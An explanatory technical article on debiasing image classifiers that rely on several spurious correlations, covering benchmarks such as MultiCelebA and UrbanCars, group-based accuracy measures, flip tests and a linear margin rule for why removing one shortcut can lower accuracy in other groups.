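# Why removing one spurious correlation can lower accuracy on others: debiasing models with several bias attributes

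## Background: shortcuts, bias attributes and debiasing

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph of a bird. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it can reach high accuracy on them by using any feature that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to the label's meaning. Debiasing means trying to stop a model from using these unrelated features. Most debiasing research has addressed one such feature at a time. Real data usually contain several, and correcting for one can lower accuracy on inputs where relying on another leads to the wrong label.

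*Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MultiCelebA, a benchmark built from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify whether a face has high cheekbones. In the training images, most faces with high cheekbones belong to young women, and most faces without them belong to older men.

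The shape of the cheekbones is the *core feature*, which determines the label. Gender and age are *bias attributes*. Each has a *spurious correlation* with the label, a link that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious correlation, such as "a woman, therefore high cheekbones". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers generally use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally. Other papers call a bias attribute a "spurious attribute", "bias variable" or "domain".

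An example is *aligned* on a bias attribute if it has the value most common in its class, and *conflicting* if it does not. A young man with high cheekbones is therefore conflicting on gender and aligned on age. With two attributes there are four groups, which Kim and colleagues label with two letters, gender first and age second: G (for "guiding") means aligned and C means conflicting. These are their training counts:

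| | Aligned on age | Conflicting on age |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned on gender** | **GG**: 60,802 images (90.8%). Young women with high cheekbones (44,582), older men with low cheekbones (16,220) | **GC**: 3,000 images (4.5%). Older women with high cheekbones (2,200), young men with low cheekbones (800) |
| **Conflicting on gender** | **CG**: 3,000 images (4.5%). Young men with high cheekbones (2,200), older women with low cheekbones (800) | **CC**: 150 images (0.2%). Older men with high cheekbones (110), young women with low cheekbones (40) |

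Alignment depends on the label as well as the bias attributes, so a young woman is in GG if her cheekbones are high and in CC if they are low.

The imbalance is partly artificial, because Kim and colleagues discarded CelebA images until 95.3% of the remainder were aligned on each attribute. The original dataset is less skewed. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports an average gender skew of 80% across 39 facial attributes.

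### How plain training picks up a shortcut

Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on input x_i with label y_i. Every example has equal weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size, and the 150 images in CC carry about 0.2% of the total. A rule based on gender alone would be right on 95.3% of the training images, as would one based on age alone, so minimizing the average loss does little to favor a rule based on cheekbones.

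Splitting accuracy by group reveals the effect. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small, standard image network, in this way. Its accuracy was 97.0% with the groups weighted as in training. By group, it was 98.2% in GG, 89.2% in GC, 58.2% in CG and 19.0% in CC. Random guessing would score 50%, so in CC the two attributes led the model to the wrong answer most of the time. Accuracy also fell far more when gender was conflicting than when age was, which suggests that the model relied more on gender.

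*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that a spurious correlation produced a harmful shortcut only when the bias attribute was easier to learn than the intended feature. The experiments used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When 99% of training images were aligned, meaning the digit had its usual colour, a model trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. A model whose training data had no such link scored 96.4%. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation barely lowered accuracy (99.97% against 100%). The network also learned the harmful correlations first. Loss on aligned examples fell quickly towards zero, while loss on conflicting examples, those without the usual colour, rose at first and fell only later.

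Gender and age are both easy by this test. Kim and colleagues trained a network only on GG images, where cheekbones, gender and age all agree, so the network could fit the labels using any of the three. Its predictions followed gender and age more closely than they followed cheekbones.

Longer training may not repair the damage, because a large network can memorise the few conflicting examples instead of learning the core feature from them. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small synthetic problem. Only the core feature predicts the label perfectly, but the spurious feature is four times larger in scale and so faster to learn. A model trained without debiasing used the spurious feature to classify the majority of each class, then memorised the exceptions using random noise in the inputs.

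Real networks behave in much the same way. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), plain training fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in the worst group. On new images from CelebA, with hair colour as the label, average accuracy was 94.8% but worst-group accuracy was only 41.1%. Tuning accounts for part of that gap. Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy with plain training on the same task by using worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the settings and when to stop training. A weak plain-training baseline can therefore make a debiasing method look better than it is.

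### What the main debiasing methods do

**Reweighting and resampling** methods need to know the bias attributes of every training example. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) describes group upweighting, which divides each example's loss by the size of its group so that small groups count as much as large ones. SUBG instead discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, following a procedure from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). This can leave very little data. With eight combinations of cheekbones, gender and age, SUBG would keep 40 MultiCelebA images from each, or 320 out of 66,952.

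GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here 𝒢 is the set of groups, one for each combination of label and attribute value, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm shifts weight during training towards groups with high loss. This has little effect once a network has memorised the training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, GroupDRO and plain training both scored 41.1% in the worst group under standard settings. With a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit, GroupDRO scored 86.7% and plain training 37.8%. Idrissi and colleagues later found that SUBG averaged 78.8% over four benchmarks,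 compared with 80.5% for GroupDRO, and took far less time to train.

**Retraining the last layer.** The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that networks often rely on spurious correlations because this layer weights the features badly. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, a network with standard training had 73.8% accuracy on its worst group, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise birds but gave the background too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits only the last layer of the trained network, using a small set of data with equal numbers from each group.

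**Separate classifiers.** Domain-independent training (DI), from Wang and colleagues, trains a separate classifier for each value of the bias attribute, all on one shared set of features. In the face example, one classifier would predict cheekbones for women and another for men, and each training image would update only the classifier for that person's gender. Because gender is constant within each classifier's training data, the classifier cannot use it to tell high cheekbones from low. For a new image, DI adds the two classifiers' scores for each label and picks the label with the highest total. In the 2019 tests, on object photographs where some classes were mostly in colour and others mostly in grey, DI scored 92.0% and plain training 88.5%.

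Attribute labels are expensive, and people can't label an attribute they haven't noticed. Some methods therefore use a biased model to find the examples that go against its shortcuts. Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to examples on which that network has high loss. *Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) trains an ordinary model first, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong when training a second model. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) and DebiAN (debiasing alternate networks) infer substitutes for the missing attribute labels.

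**Editing or augmenting the inputs.** A developer can also change the bias attribute in the training images without changing the label, for example by swapping backgrounds or adding watermarks at random. The developer must know what kind of shortcut to expect but doesn't need an attribute label for each image. In recent versions, a generative model proposes the edits and a validator, usually another model, checks whether the core feature has survived. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested such a procedure. Given a ready-made library of exact edits, it outperformed all the compared methods that used group labels, both on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two planted bias attributes. With edits generated from scratch, it outperformed plain training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

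### Tests with a single bias attribute

Researchers developed most of these methods on data with one known bias attribute. For Waterbirds, the best-known case, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and the background is the only bias attribute tested. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The usual CelebA task pairs hair colour with gender, and Colored MNIST pairs digits with colour. Tests often used a single attribute even when the data recorded several. CivilComments, a set of online comments for detecting toxicity, has labels for eight identity groups, but Idrissi and colleagues followed earlier practice and trained GroupDRO on one yes-or-no attribute, whether a comment mentions any of these groups.

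A method can pass a test like this and leave other shortcuts untouched. Suppose the developer of the cheekbone classifier knows about gender but hasn't thought of age, and weights the four combinations of cheekbones and gender equally. Gender then carries no information about the label. But the counts in the table above imply that about 95% of the images within each combination are still aligned on age, so "young, therefore high cheekbones" works as well on the rebalanced data as it did before, and a test that checks only for gender would not detect it.

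In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that correcting for one shortcut often made models rely more on another. They built UrbanCars to study the problem, with the background and a nearby object as its bias attributes. Alavi used a simplified linear model to explain why correcting for one attribute can lower accuracy where another is conflicting. An attribute that points to the right label can offset one that points to the wrong label, and correcting for the first removes that offset.

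A debiased model can also score below a plainly trained one, even when every combination of attributes counts equally. In 2021, Shrestha and colleagues found that GroupDRO scored higher than plain training on CelebA, with gender as the only bias attribute (88.5% against 80.3%), but lower on Biased MNIST, a digit dataset with seven bias attributes. There it averaged 27.2% when it had labels for one attribute at a time, against 42.0% for plain training, and it remained behind when it had labels for all seven. Kim and colleagues found a similar reversal on MultiCelebA in 2024. DFR scored 62.5% and DebiAN 55.8%, both below the published 63.8% for plain training. The four group accuracies for plain training actually average 66.2%, which makes the shortfall larger.

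## How to measure reliance on several shortcuts at once

Kim and colleagues could see some debiased models fall behind plain training because their test images had labels for both gender and age. With labels for gender alone, GC would have disappeared into GG, and CC into CG. The procedure for testing any classifier on several attributes is:

1. List every attribute that might act as a shortcut, and label the test images for each.
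2. Find the most common value of each attribute within each class of the training data. A labelled sample is enough for this.
3. Mark each test image as aligned or conflicting on each attribute, and group the images by the result. D attributes give 2^D groups: four for two attributes, eight for three and 128 for the seven in Biased MNIST.
4. Collect equal numbers of images for each group, or at least give the groups equal weight.
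5. Report the accuracy and the number of images for every group.

A test can miss a model's reliance on any attribute that isn't used to group the test images. Kim and colleagues tested models trained on MultiCelebA on images split by a third attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. Models trained without debiasing scored 11.1% on images where all three attributes were bias-conflicting, compared with 19.0% where gender and age were.

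Step 3 assumes that the classes favour different values of the attribute, which is not always true. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built some datasets in which one class had equal numbers of each attribute value and the other had a 98 to 2 split. The evenly split class has no majority value, so "aligned" is undefined for it. In such cases it is better to define the groups by label and attribute value, as most papers do.

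Step 4 matters because the most informative group is usually tiny. If jointly conflicting images make up 0.25% of the data, a random test set of 1,000 images will contain two or three. Weighting the groups equally corrects the average, but the accuracy for this group is still noisy because it is based on so few images.

### How UrbanCars is built

UrbanCars is the standard image benchmark for two shortcuts. Li and colleagues assembled it from existing photograph collections so that they could control both shortcuts exactly. Each image shows a car in the centre, and the shortcuts are the background scene and a second object on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and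 stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

In the training set, the background matches the car's type 95% of the time, and so does the object. The two are independent given the label, so multiplication gives the size of each group. The first letter here stands for the background and the second for the object:

- GG, both aligned: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%
- GC, only the object conflicting: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%
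- CG, only the background conflicting: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- CC, both conflicting: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Alavi rebuilt the dataset with the original generator, using 4,000 training images per class. At that size, CC has only 20 training images. The validation and test sets are balanced, with a quarter of the images in each group, or 250 of the 1,000 in Alavi's test set. Even with 250 images, an accuracy near 30% has a sampling error of about six points either way, so small differences between methods are unreliable without repeated runs.

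### The accuracy measures

Let A_g be the accuracy in group g and p_g that group's share of the training data. *In-distribution accuracy* weights each group by its share:

$$A_{\text{ID}} = \sum_g p_g A_g$$

*Joint-unbiased accuracy* weights all groups equally:

$$A_{\text{JU}} = \frac{1}{2^D}\sum_g A_g$$

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$A_{\text{WG}} = \min_g A_g$$

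For worst-group accuracy, most papers also separate the classes. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), for example, takes the lowest accuracy over every combination of the label and the spurious attributes, which makes eight groups on UrbanCars instead of four. The finer split can give a lower score. In Alavi's tests, plain training scored about 37% in CC with the two classes together, but 20.0% in the worst of the eight groups.

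A *gap* compares one conflicting group with in-distribution accuracy:

$$\Delta_g = A_g - A_{\text{ID}}$$

Li and colleagues report three gaps on UrbanCars: the background gap (for CG), the object gap (for GC) and the combined gap (for CC). A negative gap means that the model does worse in that group than it does overall. Other papers define the gap differently. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), for example, reports a single positive gap, calculated by subtracting worst-group accuracy from average accuracy.

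Each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Nearly everything outside GG. On UrbanCars, a model that got every CC image wrong would lose at most 0.25 points. |
| Worst-group accuracy | Any change outside the worst group, which is usually part of CC. Accuracy in GC or CG can fall while this measure rises. |
| Joint-unbiased accuracy | Trades between groups, because a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. |
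| Gap | Whether the group or the in-distribution accuracy moved. |

An average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. On MultiCelebA, Kim and colleagues report joint-unbiased accuracies of 63.8% for plain training and 64.7% for JTT. But JTT scored 33 points higher than plain training in CC and 7 higher in CG, while scoring 22 lower in GG and 28 lower in GC. Whether JTT is an improvement depends on which images the classifier will be used on.

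Delzer and Bender chose the equal-weight mean as their main measure because it doesn't require assuming which groups matter most. Li and colleagues introduced the separate gaps because worst-group accuracy covers only images where both attributes are conflicting. Reporting the accuracy for every group addresses both concerns and lets readers compute the other measures.

### From gaps to group accuracies

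Papers on UrbanCars often give only in-distribution accuracy and the three gaps, which makes them hard to compare with papers that give joint-unbiased accuracy. The conversion is simple because the group shares are known. For plain training, Li and colleagues report an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of −15.3 for the background, −11.2 for the object and −69.2 for both. Adding each gap to 97.6 gives the accuracy in that group:

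$$A_{CG} = 82.3 \qquad A_{GC} = 86.4 \qquad A_{CC} = 28.4$$

GG has no published gap, but in-distribution accuracy is a weighted sum of all four groups, so GG is the only unknown:

$$A_{GG} = \frac{97.6 - 0.0475\,(82.3 + 86.4) - 0.0025 \times 28.4}{0.9025} \approx 99.2$$

Joint-unbiased accuracy is then the plain mean:

$$A_{\text{JU}} = \frac{99.2 + 86.4 + 82.3 + 28.4}{4} \approx 74.1$$

The values for GG and the mean were calculated from the published numbers and do not appear in the paper. Kim and colleagues list the same 28.4% for CC.

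A model with 97.6% in-distribution accuracy scores about 74% when all four groups count equally. Its accuracy is 13 to 17 points lower than in GG when one attribute is misleading, and 71 points lower when both are. The drop with both is far larger than the two separate drops combined because in CC no aligned attribute offsets the misleading ones.

These baselines vary between studies, so researchers should compare a debiasing method with plain training from the same study. On the rebuilt dataset, Alavi measured 98.5% in-distribution accuracy for plain training, with gaps of −8.3, −10.1 and −61.4 points. The same arithmetic gives a joint-unbiased accuracy of about 78.8%, nearly five points above the 2023 figure.

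### Why a wider gap need not mean greater reliance

Li and colleagues treat a wider gap than under plain training as a sign that the model relies more on the shortcut, but a gap can widen for other reasons. Alavi measured both gaps and *flip rates*, the share of predictions that change when only one attribute of the image changes. The table compares plain training with JTT on UrbanCars. The two rows of group accuracies follow from the gaps.

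| | Plain training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 98.5 | 92.2 |
| Worst-group accuracy (eight groups) | 20.0 | 71.2 |
| Background gap | −8.3 | −1.2 |
| Object gap | −10.1 | −16.4 |
| Accuracy with only the background conflicting (CG) | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| Accuracy with only the object conflicting (GC) | 88.4 | 75.8 |
| Background flip rate | 22.9 | 14.6 |
| Object flip rate | 18.0 | 13.7 |

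The other rows contradict both conclusions that JTT's gaps suggest, namely that JTT almost stopped the model from using the background and that it made the model use the object more.

The background gap shrank by 7.1 points, but accuracy in CG rose by only 0.8. The other 6.3 points came from lower in-distribution accuracy, the baseline for measuring the gap. Swapping the background changed 14.6% of predictions, so the model was still using it.

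The object gap widened by 6.3 points, which reflects only half of the 12.6-point fall in GC accuracy, because in-distribution accuracy also fell. That loss matters to anyone whose images look like those in GC. Yet swapping the object changed fewer predictions than before. Accuracy in GC probably fell because the background now gave the model less help on images where the object misled it. The evidence is limited to three training runs, and JTT's object gap varied between them with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but it is enough to show that a gap alone cannot establish what a model relies on.

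A model with small gaps can still have low accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a model with SUBG, using labels for both attributes, all three gaps were within 6.3 points of zero, but in-distribution accuracy was only 71.1%.

### Flip tests

A flip test measures reliance directly because it changes only the attribute in question. For n test images, the flip rate for attribute j is

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(j)}) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

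where f(x_i) is the model's prediction for image i, x_i^(j) is the same image with attribute j changed, and the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. Flip rates are comparable only if the editing rule is the same. If the new background is drawn at random from both types, for instance, about half the swaps will leave the type unchanged.

Exact swaps are possible on UrbanCars because Alavi stored the car, the background and the object as separate layers. Ordinary photographs have no layers, so a tester must edit them. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to change features associated with sex, such as facial hair and jawline, in photographs from the face collections CelebA and LFW. Five people then judged each pair of original and edited images, and the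 researchers kept a pair only if at least three called it correct. That left 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs. Five other people checked the remaining pairs. On CelebA, they found that the edit had changed the person's apparent sex in 96.5% of pairs and had preserved hair colour and smile about 96% of the time.

That much filtering is probably necessary. When Alavi used the same editor on birds and cars without protecting the main object, the editor altered the object in 75–81% of images. A flip test on those edits would mix reliance on the background with a legitimate response to the changed object. When the object was protected, many edits that an automatic checker accepted had not changed the background type, so a flip test on them would understate reliance.

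Jung and colleagues also showed why each attribute needs its own flip test. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair and compared plain training with counterfactual pairing, which penalises the model for treating an image and its edited copy differently. They measured group disparity as the largest difference between the sexes in how often the model predicted a given label for people with the same true label.

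| | Plain training | Counterfactual pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flip with sex | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Predictions that flip with hair length | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Group disparity (percentage points) | 47.1 | 51.0 |

Judged only by the flip test for sex, the method succeeded, but the disparity between the sexes grew. The flip test for hair length suggests that this happened because the model had come to rely more on hair length, which tends to correlate with sex. In Alavi's JTT comparison, the gap also widened, but reliance on the other attribute fell. The two cases could not have been distinguished from group accuracies alone.

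Flip rates should be reported with group accuracies, because a model that gives every image the same label has a flip rate of zero. A flip is also not always an error, since a swap can turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

A harder problem is that one shortcut can hide a model's reliance on another. Suppose the core feature adds 1 to the score for the correct label, and each of two shortcuts adds 0.8 when aligned and subtracts 0.8 when conflicting. With everything aligned, the score is 2.6. Changing one shortcut lowers it to 1.0, so the prediction stays the same. Changing both lowers it to −0.6, and the prediction is wrong. On such images, the flip rate for each shortcut would be zero, even though the model fails whenever both conflict with the label. Alavi saw this with eight planted shortcuts, where a test based on flip rates found none of them in three of five runs. Measuring how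 far each edit moved the model's score, whether or not the prediction changed, revealed all eight. Testers can also change several attributes together.

Scores are more sensitive than predictions, but they also respond to edits that should not matter. To account for this, researchers can measure how much the score changes under a placebo edit, such as replacing one city background with another. Alavi ran 64 checks in which the edit being tested was itself a placebo. When Alavi compared these edits only with slight changes in brightness and blur, 14 of the 64 registered as real effects. None did when Alavi also compared them with a second placebo.

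ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has no shortcut labels, so Li and colleagues compared accuracy on original and altered versions of the test images. Their ImageNet-W adds a watermark to every test image, because many training photographs of cartons have one. The watermark gap is accuracy on these copies minus accuracy on the originals. For a standard ResNet-50, it was −26.7 points (76.1% to 49.4%), while accuracy on the carton class rose by 40 points. Similar comparisons measure reliance on texture and background. These comparisons need no attribute labels, but they measure only the net change in accuracy, so predictions that change from wrong to right cancel out those that change from right to wrong.

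### Which labels choose the model

Developers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings and stopping points, and keep the one that does best on a validation set. The labels on that set therefore influence the result even when the training method uses none. *Just Train Twice*, for example, tunes its method by worst-group error on a small labelled validation set.

This tuning can account for much of a method's apparent success. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose models using only class labels. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was then 53.3%, below the 57.5% of plain training. Kim and colleagues list 81.5% for JTT on the same dataset. The two studies differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with Puli and colleagues' argument that such methods rely heavily on validation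 labels to avoid shortcuts.

With several bias attributes, labels for only one of them can favour the wrong model. Consider two invented models on a validation set with equal numbers in each group, where the developer has labelled only the background:

| | GG | GC | CG | CC | Lowest accuracy by background alone | Lowest accuracy by both attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 60 | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 60 |
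| Model 2 | 95 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

Without object labels, the developer sees GG and GC as one group and CG and CC as another. Model 1 does not use the background at all and scores higher by that measure, although it depends heavily on the object and is worse both in its weakest group and on average. If the validation set had the same skew as the training set, only 5% of the images in each visible group would have a conflicting object, and Model 1 would score nearly 14 points higher.

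How much the choice of validation labels matters depends on how different the candidate models are. Li and colleagues chose when to stop plain training using validation labels for both attributes, for the background alone, and for the object alone, and no gap changed by more than a point. When they tested debiasing methods with labels for only one attribute, the gap for the other attribute widened. But they had removed the other attribute's labels from both the training and validation data, so those results cannot show how much of the harm came from model selection.

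The validation set also has to be large enough. Delzer and Bender deliberately used validation sets of 200 images with the same skew as the training data, which left two images in each of the smallest groups. Accuracy in those groups can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found that choosing models and settings became unreliable. A developer without attribute labels can instead select models by their lowest accuracy in any class, as Zheng and colleagues did. This guards against a model that neglects a whole class, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still score well in every class if the validation set is skewed. Puli and colleagues point out that if the core feature determines the label perfectly, the model with the highest validation accuracy must still rely more on that feature than on the shortcut. The argument is weaker when the core feature is hard to read or the labels contain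 errors, because a model that uses shortcuts can then have the highest validation accuracy.

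## Why removing one shortcut lowers accuracy where another misleads

In MultiCelebA, an older woman with high cheekbones belongs to the GC group because her gender is correlated with the correct label and her age with the wrong one. A model that stops using gender loses the cue that was offsetting her age. Alavi's linear model gives the exact condition under which this loss changes a prediction.

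### The margin rule

The model has two equally common labels, +1 and −1, one core feature and any number of shortcuts. On each input, every feature points to one of the two labels. Let r_f be the fraction of training inputs on which feature f points to the correct label. The features are independent given the label, so a misleading background doesn't change the probability that the object is misleading too.

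Suppose a feature points to +1. It does so with probability r_f if the label is +1, and with probability 1 − r_f if the label is −1. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is the feature's *salience*:

$$s_f = \log\frac{r_f}{1-r_f}$$

Salience is 0 for a feature that is right half the time, 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 2.94 for one that is right 95% of the time.

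When features are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Write v_f = +1 if feature f points to the label +1, and v_f = −1 if it points to the other label. With c standing for the core feature and j for each shortcut, the log-odds that the label is +1 are

$$s_c v_c + \sum_j s_j v_j$$

Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, computes a weighted sum of this form and predicts +1 when the sum is positive. With unlimited training data, its weights match the saliences.

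To see whether a group is classified correctly, multiply the sum by the true label. Aligned shortcuts then add their salience and conflicting ones subtract it. As long as the core feature points to the correct label, the *margin* of group g is

$$M_g = s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{conflicting}} s_j$$

The classifier is right on the whole group if M_g is above zero and wrong on the whole group otherwise.

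In this model, removing a shortcut means editing every training input so that the attribute takes a random value, for example by pasting each bird onto land or water at the toss of a coin. The attribute is then right half the time, and its salience drops to 0. The other saliences stay the same because the features are independent. Removing shortcut j therefore raises the margin by s_j in groups where it was conflicting, and lowers it by s_j in groups where it was aligned. An aligned group goes from right to wrong exactly when

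$$0 < M_g \le s_j$$

The left side means that the group was right before the removal. The right side means that the removal uses up its whole margin.

For GC in the face example, the margin under plain training is s_c + s_gender − s_age. Removing gender makes the classifier fail there if

$$s_{\text{age}} - s_{\text{gender}} < s_c \le s_{\text{age}}$$

In words, age must be at least as strong as the core feature, but weaker than the core feature and gender combined.

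The rule also explains why a drop in accuracy may not show up in worst-group accuracy. The margin is lowest in the groups where every remaining shortcut misleads, and there it equals s_c minus the saliences of those shortcuts. Removing a shortcut raises this lowest margin, so in this model worst-group accuracy never falls, even if accuracy in other groups does.

### A worked example

Suppose that the shape of the cheekbones is right for 90% of the training images, and that gender and age are each right for 95%, which is close to their actual alignment in MultiCelebA. Suppose also that the cheekbones are always right in the test images. The margins are then:

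| Shortcuts removed | GG | GC | CG | CC | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.08 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.68 | 75% |
| Gender | 5.14 | −0.74 | 5.14 | −0.74 | 50% |
| Gender and age | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 100% |

Under plain training, gender and age cancel out in GC and CG, so the cheekbones determine the prediction, and the model misclassifies only CC. Once gender is removed, age (2.94) outweighs the cheekbones (2.20) wherever the two disagree, and the model misclassifies GC as well. Joint-unbiased accuracy falls by 25 points, while worst-group accuracy stays at 0%. Removing age too raises accuracy to 100% in every group.

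Removing gender leaves the weight on age at 2.94, so changing age would move the score by exactly as much as before, yet accuracy in GC falls from 100% to 0%. A flip test would make the classifier seem more reliant on age. On inputs distributed as in training, flipping age changes 14% of the predictions under plain training, because age matters only when gender and cheekbones disagree. Without gender, age decides every prediction, so flipping it changes all of them.

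Whether removing one shortcut helps or harms depends on how strong the shortcuts are compared with the core feature. With a core feature that is right 90% of the time and two equally strong shortcuts, there are three cases:

- If each shortcut is right less than 75% of the time, plain training already gets every group right.
- From 75% up to 90%, plain training fails in CC, and removing either shortcut fixes it.
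- From 90% upwards, removing only one shortcut lowers joint-unbiased accuracy from 75% to 50%.

The shortcuts in UrbanCars and MultiCelebA predict the correct label about 95% of the time. By this rule, removing one would do harm unless the classifier identified the core feature correctly in more than 95% of images.

If the core feature is wrong in 10% of the test images, as it was in training, plain training scores 100% in GG, 90% in GC and CG, and 0% in CC. It makes no mistakes in GG because two aligned shortcuts outweigh a misleading core feature. Removing both shortcuts gives 90% in every group, so GG loses 10 points. Joint-unbiased accuracy falls from 70% to 50% when gender is removed, then rises to 90% when age is removed too. In-distribution accuracy falls at each step, from 98.8% to 95% to 90%, so a developer who checked only that measure would conclude that each removal had made the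 classifier worse.

### Tests on simulated data and images

Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data that met its assumptions. In 200 random problems with three shortcuts each, the rule predicted the direction of 99.4% of 19,200 accuracy comparisons, and 98.4% of the losses it predicted occurred. The few errors were in groups with margins close to zero. These results confirm that the algebra holds with finite data, but they provide little evidence about real images.

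When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs in the simulations, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. In the face example, if gender were randomised in half of the images, gender would still indicate the right label 72.5% of the time, with a salience of 0.97. The margin in GC would be 2.20 + 0.97 − 2.94 = 0.23, so the classifier would still be right in GC, but it would also still be wrong in CC. A partial correction can therefore look safer than a complete one because it removes less of the shortcut.

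The next test used photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. Alavi added four shortcuts: a white or black corner patch, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 five times for each of the 16 possible choices of which shortcuts to remove, then tested every network on all 16 combinations of shortcuts that matched or conflicted with the label.

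This gave 512 comparisons of a group's accuracy before and after removing one more shortcut. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the removed shortcut had been aligned and a remaining one was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

The rule's prediction failed for groups whose misleading shortcuts had already been removed. Removing an aligned shortcut should have made no difference there, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. The loss was 24.5 points when the removed shortcut was the last of the four, and only 1.8 points otherwise. This is probably because the core feature was weak. The networks could classify only about 73% of the images from the animal alone, and aligned shortcuts had been correcting the remaining errors, as they did in GG when the cheekbones were sometimes wrong.

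Removing one, two or three of the four shortcuts had little effect on joint-unbiased accuracy in this experiment, because gains in some groups roughly cancelled losses in others. Accuracy was 51.1% with plain training and between 50.0% and 55.8% after these partial corrections. Removing all four raised it to 72.4%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 70.9%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 99.2% to 73.0%.

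The benefit did not carry over to other shortcuts either. Alavi added four more shortcuts and removed only the original four. In groups where only the new ones were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and rose in none.

A neural network isn't linear, so the effects of its shortcuts may not add up as they do in the linear model, but here they nearly did. Alavi measured how much each shortcut alone moved the score for each image, then added these effects to predict accuracy in groups with several conflicting shortcuts. The predictions were off by one percentage point on average.

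**Birds with a background and a watermark.** For a more realistic test, Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark on some of the images. In training, the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the images and the watermark in 90%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over five runs. The first letter stands for the background and the second for the watermark. The joint-unbiased accuracies are calculated from the group accuracies.

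| Shortcuts removed | GG | GC | CG | CC | Worst-group accuracy | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 89 |
| Background | 99.3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 96 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 93 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 98 |

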